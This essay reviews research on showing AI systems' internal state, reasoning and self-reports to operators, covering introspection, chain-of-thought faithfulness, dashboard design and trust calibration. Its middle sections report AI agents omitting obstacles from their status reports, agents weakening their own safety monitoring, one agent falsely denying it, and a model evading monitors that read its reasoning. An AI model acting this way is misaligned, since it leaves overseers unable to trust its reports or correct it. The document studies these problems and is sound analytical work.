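It is also possible that these models detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B had been good at telling injections from ordinary trials, but it often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, it performed close to chance. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change. Either way, a warning that something is unusual would be useful on a dashboard,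 but the operator could not tell from it what was wrong or whether the prompt was to blame.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could not report changes to their own computation. He altered the computation, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham trials. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models did no better than guessing. Probes could detect the change from the activations, though, with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, and a model trained to report such changes got all 200 of its test trials right.

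This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zou and colleagues, whose models were of similar size. The choice of injection probably explains part of the difference. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter model which of nine sentences they had disturbed. It was right 89.6% of the time when they injected the disturbance at the first layer and 37.7% when they injected it six layers later. A probe could also locate the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights, where chance is 11.1%. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that finds it may have no wider view of its own computation.

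Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a case closer to ordinary learning than an artificially injected concept. They trained a model to choose products for 100 characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise of a washing machine, and then asked it to state the weights behind its choices. Partway through training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers never trained the model to describe itself. An operator who looked only at the quality of the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger one in the explanations.

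### Displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning seems more promising than asking the model about its state, because the model writes it while working. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately describes the computation that led to the answer. They can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test it through the model's behaviour.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, the hint very likely influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment set the pattern for later work.

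Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of hints that came from the user's opinion. These gaps are a problem for operators because users often mention what they believe when they ask a question. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

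A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the answers may leave it out simply because they are short and people usually want a conclusion. Either way, a display that shows only the answer would hide most of the acknowledgements.

None of these percentages is very reliable. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a possible difference of up to 30 points between classifiers. A hint test also checks for only one planted influence, so a model that passes could still leave out others.

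*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses two measures that depend less on a single kind of clue. To measure faithfulness, the researchers give a second model the first model's answer and reasoning, and have it predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the reasoning improves the prediction, it contains information about how the first model decides. Monitorability is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect something that changed the answer. Reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it is not a complete account.

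*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a vendor shows only a summary of the reasoning, testing the original text doesn't establish whether the summary is faithful.

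### Agents' accounts of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short account of what it did, which a dashboard can show as the task's status. The account describes events outside the network, such as files and tool calls, so it should be easier to get right than a report about activations. It can still be wrong, and omissions are particularly hard to spot.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent updating a sales report can't find the figures for March, it might fill the gap with an estimate and write "report updated". That statement is true and the status light turns green, but the operator doesn't learn that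 the March figures are estimated. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. Operators can add instructions too, but they would need to repeat the test on their own tasks to know whether the instructions had worked.

Worse, a model can falsely deny what it did. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), covered two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The agent may not have planned to deceive anyone, since a model can produce the answer an agent would normally give without checking what it did, but an operator who relies on that answer is still misled.

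In both cases, operators can check the activity log, which would contain the failed attempt to open the March file whatever the agent wrote afterwards. The log can expose a false denial only if the agent can't edit it or switch it off.

### Which self-reports belong on a dashboard

A model's report can generally go on a dashboard if the operator can check it against something the model didn't write. Operators can check progress updates and summaries this way, so a dashboard can show them under a label such as "written by the agent, not checked". The software should count failed tool calls and missing files from the log and show the counts next to the summary. If the agent writes the counts too, they will probably leave out the same problems as the summary.

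Confidence ratings can also be useful, because the operator can compare them with results. In Ferrara's experiment, one model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, but it was noticeably less confident when he had altered its computation. A suitable label would show the rating with its past accuracy, for example "model's own estimate: of 200 similar tasks rated green, 150 succeeded". The count should restart whenever the vendor changes the model, since self-reports can change a great deal while performance stays almost the same.

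Displayed reasoning is worth including as a source of warnings. If the agent mentions in it that it guessed a figure, the operator should look into it, but the agent may also guess without mentioning it. The label could read "text the model wrote before answering; may omit what influenced the answer", and it should indicate when the text shown is a summary.

On present evidence, an operator's dashboard should not show a model's ratings of its own focus, mood or wellbeing. Researchers may have reasons to collect these ratings, and if so the display should give the exact question and reply, such as "asked to rate its focus from 0 to 9, the model answered 8". A gauge reading "focus: 80%" would present the same reply as if it were a measurement of the network. An agent's statement that nothing went wrong should never be enough by itself to turn a light green.

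## What do operators gain from seeing internal state?

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the aquarium's website, and the agent buys the tickets. When the class arrives, the aquarium demands a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the children lived in the state.

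A display of the agent's internal state could have helped in four ways. The teacher might have caught the error early by seeing the agent open the residents' price list and stopping it. With the right controls, the teacher could have corrected the wrong assumption by changing "resident" to "non-resident". The teacher might also have noticed that the request never mentioned where the children lived. After the trip, a record could have helped the school work out who was responsible for the surcharge. Each of these gains needs a different display, and the evidence is much better for some than for others, though people often call them all "transparency".

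### Catching errors early

Operators can sometimes catch an agent's mistakes by watching it work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched runs for errors or wrong assumptions. One saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the raw record of the agent's reasoning and actions hard to follow. One regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it, and another, who had no technical background, couldn't judge what the agent was doing and basically trusted it.

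People may also watch less closely than they think. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with 12 interviews about everyday AI use, found that users' oversight often lapses without their noticing.

A full record doesn't reliably expose errors afterwards either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an agent called Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. It showed them its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Excluding runs that had technical problems or ran out of time, the participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In most of the failed appetizer lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a relevant section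 of the recipe site, although its heading was visible on the screen.

The researchers then tried three shorter summaries on another 12 people, who found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. The researchers built a final version around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. A third group of 12 found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

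Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a prototype of a more selective display that works during the run. It is a panel beside the agent's chat. A smaller model reads the run and lists decisions that the agent has made without instructions, such as its formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. Each entry links to evidence, such as the agent's code or reasoning. The panel also suggests ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

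Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. Afterwards they rated both experiences from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
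| I made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | No |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5 | 6 | No |

The logs support the attention ratings. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, compared with 35% when they didn't. Six people also described catching unwanted decisions during a run. One realized the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in before the game was finished.

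The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring whether people catch errors, and the results are disappointing. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it doesn't establish one. It is also unclear how much the list of decisions helped, because the study compared the panel with no panel at all, and a chat box alone might have kept people from wandering off. Five participants said novelty was one reason for their interest.

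### Correcting wrong assumptions

TalkTuner, the prototype that shows a chatbot's estimates of its user's traits, also lets the user change those estimates. Chen and colleagues tested it with 19 people in the study that produced the accuracy figures for real conversations. Each person used a plain chatbot, one that displayed the estimates, and one that also had controls for changing them. A user could set gender to 100% male, for example, and have the chatbot answer again.

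One man asked the chatbot for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives. When he moved the setting for his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. Nearly half the participants found biased answers, and three said the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman who got better answers this way said she was sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

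An operator can use a pair of answers to decide what bias to test for, but not to measure how common it is. A travel company that wanted to use this chatbot could submit the same request a hundred times at each setting and count the days in each suggested holiday. Without the readings and controls, an operator might not think to check whether a customer's apparent income affects the length of the holiday.

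Participants valued the controls, especially when the chatbot made wrong assumptions about them. On a 7-point scale, they rated their desire to use the controls 6.0 on average and their desire to see the readings 6.1. Five people said, without prompting, that they preferred the controls to describing themselves in a long message. The study didn't measure how much participants would value the readings alone, since they filled in questionnaires only after using the plain version and the full one. I suspect the readings would be much less useful without the controls, because a user who saw a wrong assumption would still have to argue with the chatbot to change it.

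Five people were uncomfortable that the chatbot was inferring their demographics, and seven worried about privacy, including that such inferences could be used for targeted advertising. One said that a person with little money might not enjoy having to select "low" to get suitable answers. But one of the people who had felt misunderstood said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

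Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, all had at least a college degree, and most came from science or technology. They had all used chatbots before, and the experimenters encouraged them to think aloud. People without access to the model's internals found a bias that its investigators had missed, which shows that a gain is possible. But we can't infer from this sample how many of a bank's customers would find one, or whether they would leave the panel open after the first week.

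### Noticing what one failed to specify

The teacher could not have found a mistake by checking the aquarium agent's work, because the price was correct for the request as written. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues call such an answer valid for the task but not for the user. More capable agents won't remove this problem, because they will still lack information that nobody has given them.

Sidecar helped a little with this. One participant said its list revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". The list was less useful when it covered decisions the user didn't want to make. A designer without a coding background saw entries about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font.

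*Agentic Path Maps* reports a more rigorous test, in which a display showed an agent's choices next to the alternatives. The 48 participants, novice analysts who knew some statistics, considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses that experts considered defensible. These differed in choices such as the statistical model and which other factors to adjust for, and their results ranged from positive to negative.

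For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices behind each. They gave an estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved towards the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

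If someone first guesses 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6, the weight is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it. Seeing the alternatives lowered the weight by 0.28 on average, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. In the example, a drop of 0.28 would change the final estimate from 6 to about 3.8.

Participants also took about 138 seconds longer to review the results and found the task more demanding. Their final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results, but they were almost as certain of them. Nine analyses had at most a slightly larger effect than three, and participants reported a little less of the kind of effort that helps learning, so a few analyses may be enough.

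People rarely came up with alternatives themselves, and only six named a specific different model or factor to adjust for when asked what they would try next. This is the best evidence for displaying such choices, because an ordinary activity log shows an operator only what the agent did, and the operator has to imagine what else it could have done.

The measured effect is probably larger than it would be in practice. The single-analysis condition used extreme results to test whether people would anchor on them, but a real agent's result will often fall near the middle of the range, where anchoring does less harm. The study also departed from its registered plan by removing outliers, after some participants gave strange estimates. And human experts had designed the nine analyses. An agent that came up with its own alternatives might leave out the one that mattered, just as the aquarium agent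 never raised the question of residency.

### Holding someone to account afterwards

None of these studies tested whether a record helps an investigator, a customer or a court decide who was responsible for a bad outcome. They examined an earlier step, whether people can review an agent's work afterward, and the results are not encouraging.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers oversee agents at every stage. They restrict what an agent may do, plan with it, monitor it and review the result. But they find agent-written code hard to review, and some take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described spot-checking rather than full review.

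A record is also useless for accountability if it is wrong. In one of the Magentic-UI pizza orders, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log reported three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. If the customer later complained, the log would be evidence for the wrong side. A screenshot of the cart would settle the dispute, so the record should include evidence besides the agent's own account.

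The record should also include what the operator saw. Suppose the aquarium agent had written "assuming state residents" somewhere in a log of several hundred lines. The vendor could argue that the teacher had been told, and the teacher would be formally responsible despite never having had a realistic chance of finding the line. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability" when displays merely describe and summarize an agent's steps. A company that wants its staff to answer for an agent's decisions would do better to record which assumptions it showed them and which ones they approved.

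### How much to show

Operators of drones, aircraft and power plants faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested whether these operators do better when an automated system shows its reasoning and plans. The researchers often measure operators' situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

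Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. The benefit depended on the operator's job, and information seems to help most when the operator has a decision to make with it. When people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, more information generally helped them judge well without adding to their workload. When they supervised a system and could take over, the results were moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance. When they only watched, the benefits were unclear, partly because few of those experiments measured performance.

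The experiments have their own weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants. Awareness also improved inconsistently across the nine studies that measured it.

One set of experiments in the review, with licensed nuclear operators, shows how much placement can matter. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled, along with spoken and visual updates. In a later experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and operators who saw its activities on separate displays detected fewer problems than operators without those displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that people struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention. The same could happen with Sidecar, since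 many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code.

The kind of information matters too. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Showing students how the system had reached its advice and the outcome it predicted made them faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. Labelling the system "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall effect. When the label was "somewhat" confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. Similarly, a coloured confidence light on a coding agent could easily make people more or less cautious without helping them see what is wrong.

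Even useful explanations can make people too willing to accept a system's advice. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, participants improved mainly by accepting more correct advice, and less by rejecting incorrect advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, but also increased dependence on the automation. The gains justify that dependence only while the automation is usually right.

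*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' raw reasoning text with two interactive views that group the text into phases and summarize each one. With the grouped views, the 18 participants described the model's strategy somewhat better and generally found the work easier. They didn't finish significantly faster, and they were no better at judging whether the answer was right. However, the questions were easy, and 17 of the 18 judged correctly even with the raw text, which left almost no room for improvement.

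Extra information often left workload unchanged or lower in these experiments, but it raised workload with Sidecar and the path maps. The drone operators already had to weigh fuel, distance and weather, so the display probably did some of that work for them. Grouping a long reasoning text also saves work. Sidecar and the path maps instead gave people decisions they would otherwise have unknowingly left to the agent. Some of the added effort is therefore part of the benefit, but suggestions that ran too far ahead also tired out some Sidecar users, and one described a loop in which each idea she followed up produced another.

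Operators therefore have to choose where to spend the effort. If every review took 138 seconds longer, as with the path maps, a person checking 100 runs a day would need almost four extra hours. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues recommend the maps for high-stakes tasks that depend on the user's circumstances. For the aquarium trip, it would probably have been enough to show one line before payment, "price assumes all children live in the state".

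## Can a display raise trust without improving judgement?

If the teacher planning the aquarium trip had seen the line about state residents, they would probably have trusted the agent less, and the class would have avoided the surcharge. A row of green ticks could have made the teacher trust the agent more and left the class paying the surcharge. Operators need a display that helps them calibrate their trust, which means relying on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Many studies measure average trust instead, and a rise in the average doesn't show whether trust has become better calibrated.

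In this invented example, an AI system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. The last column shows the number of right recommendations the reviewer accepted plus the number of wrong ones they rejected.

| Display | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Reviewer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
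| A | 68 | 18 | 86 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 6 | 86 | 94 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 62 | 78 |

Displays A and B raise acceptance by the same amount, but A does not improve the reviewer's judgement. C improves judgement while lowering acceptance, although it would probably come last in a survey of trust.

A reviewer's accuracy can also be a misleading measure of their judgement. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every answer will be right 95% of the time without catching any errors. A study therefore has to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that one could have recognised as wrong.

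### The persona display

*Neural Transparency* describes the prototype that predicts a chatbot's personality from its instructions, and tests whether people benefit from the prediction. Eighty people in the United States each wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. They guessed how strongly it would show various traits and rated their trust in it. Then 42 saw the predicted traits in a circular chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their bot and could rewrite its instructions.

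Afterwards, average trust was 5.60 out of 7 in the group with the chart and 5.13 in the other group. If the chart had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.042). The researchers conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but the evidence for this is rather weak. The chart group was slightly more trusting before anyone saw the chart, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. Final trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance.

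People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05, but it made no measurable difference to what they did. They wrote 1.64 versions of their instructions on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar predicted personalities.

We can't tell from the study whether the chart improved people's predictions, because they guessed the traits only once, before seeing it. After the chat, they rated their own ability to foresee unintended behaviour, and the two groups gave similar ratings.

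Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits in those first guesses, before they had used the display. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the persona scores indicated. Their guesses still rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had some idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait. The researchers acknowledge that converting the guesses to the chart's scale may have exaggerated the errors.

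The researchers suggest that the task was too easy, or the session too short, for the chart to change anyone's behaviour. This is plausible, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable emotional-support bot. The researchers also argue that such a display supports informed consent even if it gives no extra control, but that claim needs evidence that people came away better informed. The chart may be able to warn users of problems. A good display would have lowered the trust of one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chart gave these little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

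### Displayed reasoning

Experiments on displayed reasoning offer better evidence, because several measure what people decide after reading it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and the right decision was determined by a formula that gave personality the most weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made recommendations using only the education and experience scores. Participants had the same two scores for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20, they also had the personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

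Participants first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and a third group read three lines of argument.

| Result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
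|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra knowledge (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, though the length of the reasoning made no significant difference. Agreement rose by up to 2 points when participants knew no more than the AI, and by about 4 points when they knew something important that the AI didn't. If their trust had been calibrated, the second increase should have been smaller than the first. Participants knew exactly what the AI was missing, so telling people about a limitation once is evidently not enough.

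These effects are small. About four more hiring decisions in every 100 would follow the AI, and every group still became much more accurate with the personality score. Some of the decline in the last row may be an artefact. The reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where following the AI was usually wise, which left less room for improvement on the rest.

Agreement figures don't show whether people accepted the right recommendations or the wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted the two separately. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, so they had to judge each answer by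 whatever came with it. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so accepting 30 right answers and 27 wrong ones gives a false trust of 27/57, or 47%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
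| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The researchers draw the same conclusion about reasoning, but people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and false trust was highest with no explanation. They also say that only arguments for and against an answer led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but summaries did so too, by a smaller amount.

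All of this may be noise, however. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap in that column is 11 points.

Participants in the same study were asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so the text people most often found helpful was the least connected to how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those accepted answers were wrong.

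Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a key step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

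Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, so they probably caught some of the omissions by guessing. Omissions were also the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined.

Average trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.86 with an omission, 2.33 with a contradiction and 2.22 with an invention. The drop partly reflects calibrated trust, but it was concentrated among people who noticed an error. They gave an average rating of 1.99, while those who missed one gave 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning. Readers can't lower their trust in response to an error they haven't seen, though some of the gap may exist because people who already disliked the verdict looked harder for mistakes.

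Wording also affected how often participants noticed errors. They noticed them 50.4% of the time when the text used hedges such as "might" and 40.5% of the time when it used confident phrases such as "without doubt", while their reported trust hardly changed. In both cases the researchers had asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so an operator who only glances at a panel would probably notice fewer.

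### Explanations without content

An explanation may also persuade people even when it tells them nothing new. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages, 60% agreed to the bare request, 94% agreed if she added that she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

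Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was.

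All ten people who saw real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine who saw empty explanations and two who saw none. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real explanations. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

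Groups of ten are very small, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One was that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This is an unsupported claim about the salad, but it alone might account for the four salads. A dashboard label such as "confidence adjusted by the reasoning engine" would work in much the same way.

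Poor explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and showed them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when they had these explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People seem harder to persuade when they have their own opinion or can see that an explanation is nonsense.

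*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with 1,192 people, who rated news headlines and trivia as true or false before and after reading feedback written by GPT-3. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but the deceptive ones lost credibility when the stated reason didn't support the conclusion. The study's materials are open to question, though, because one example of a deceptive explanation is that an aeroplane's black box is painted bright orange, which is true.

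Even a description of a system can raise expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, the description made participants expect to do better. In the second, they also rated their performance more highly afterwards. Error rates did not change significantly.

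Kosch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which users were more satisfied when given settings for a social media feed, even though the settings did nothing. So users' enthusiasm for a dashboard's controls isn't evidence that the controls work. TalkTuner's makers compared the chatbot's answers and found that the sliders did change them.

### The labour illusion

Many agents list their searches and file reads on screen as they work. This can impress people even if they learn nothing from the list. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied the effect with a mock travel website. One version showed only a progress bar while it searched for flights. The other also showed the names of the sites it was searching and the fares it had found so far.

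In one experiment, 118 people compared a site that gave instant results with one that made them wait for the same flights and prices. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. People who saw the work thought the site had made more effort for them and felt more grateful to the company. Those who felt more grateful tended to rate the service higher.

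The amount of work seemed to matter much less. Buell and Norton varied the number of sites searched from 3 to 36, and this had no significant effect on ratings overall. But the benefit of displaying the work was clear only with 36 sites, so a very short list may not impress people. A coding agent that reads 40 files in view of its operator will look diligent whether or not it reads the right ones.

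Two recent studies suggest that timing affects opinions of chatbots too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that answers did worse when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually, but that slowing them further didn't help. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which used the same model throughout, modest pauses could make answers seem more useful, and trust stayed high even with a 20-second delay. Chen, Gao and Liang displayed the model's reasoning word by word, so some of its effect on hiring decisions may have come from watching it appear rather than from the arguments.

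Visible effort stops helping when the result is plainly bad. In another experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that gave each person a single match. When the match had an unattractive photo, people who had watched the site search for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47 out of 7, while those who got the match instantly rated it 3.24. Anyone can judge a photo at a glance, but an operator who receives an agent's summary of 50 contracts can't tell from the summary that the agent missed a clause, and may keep trusting the agent because it appeared to work hard.

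### When displays improve judgement

Higher trust on a questionnaire may be harmless if people behave as before. Park and colleagues cite a theory by Lee and See (2004) in which beliefs about a machine lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, and any of these links can fail. The persona display may be an example, since people with the chart reported more trust but revised their chatbots no more or less than those without it.

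This doesn't explain the hiring experiment, in which people deferred more to the AI even though they were paid to be right. Questionnaires can also miss harm. Confident wording made people notice fewer errors without changing their reported trust, so a vendor that surveyed its customers about trust would have missed the problem.

Some displays seem to reduce overreliance. Showing arguments for and against an answer may be one of them, but the evidence from Palod and colleagues is too thin to settle it. They also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. However, making people more cautious is not enough to improve their judgement. Bo and colleagues, whom Palod and colleagues also cite, tested several interventions that reduced overreliance but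 did not improve appropriate reliance. Similarly, students in the simulated vehicle missions who saw the "somewhat confident" label rejected more good advice along with the bad.

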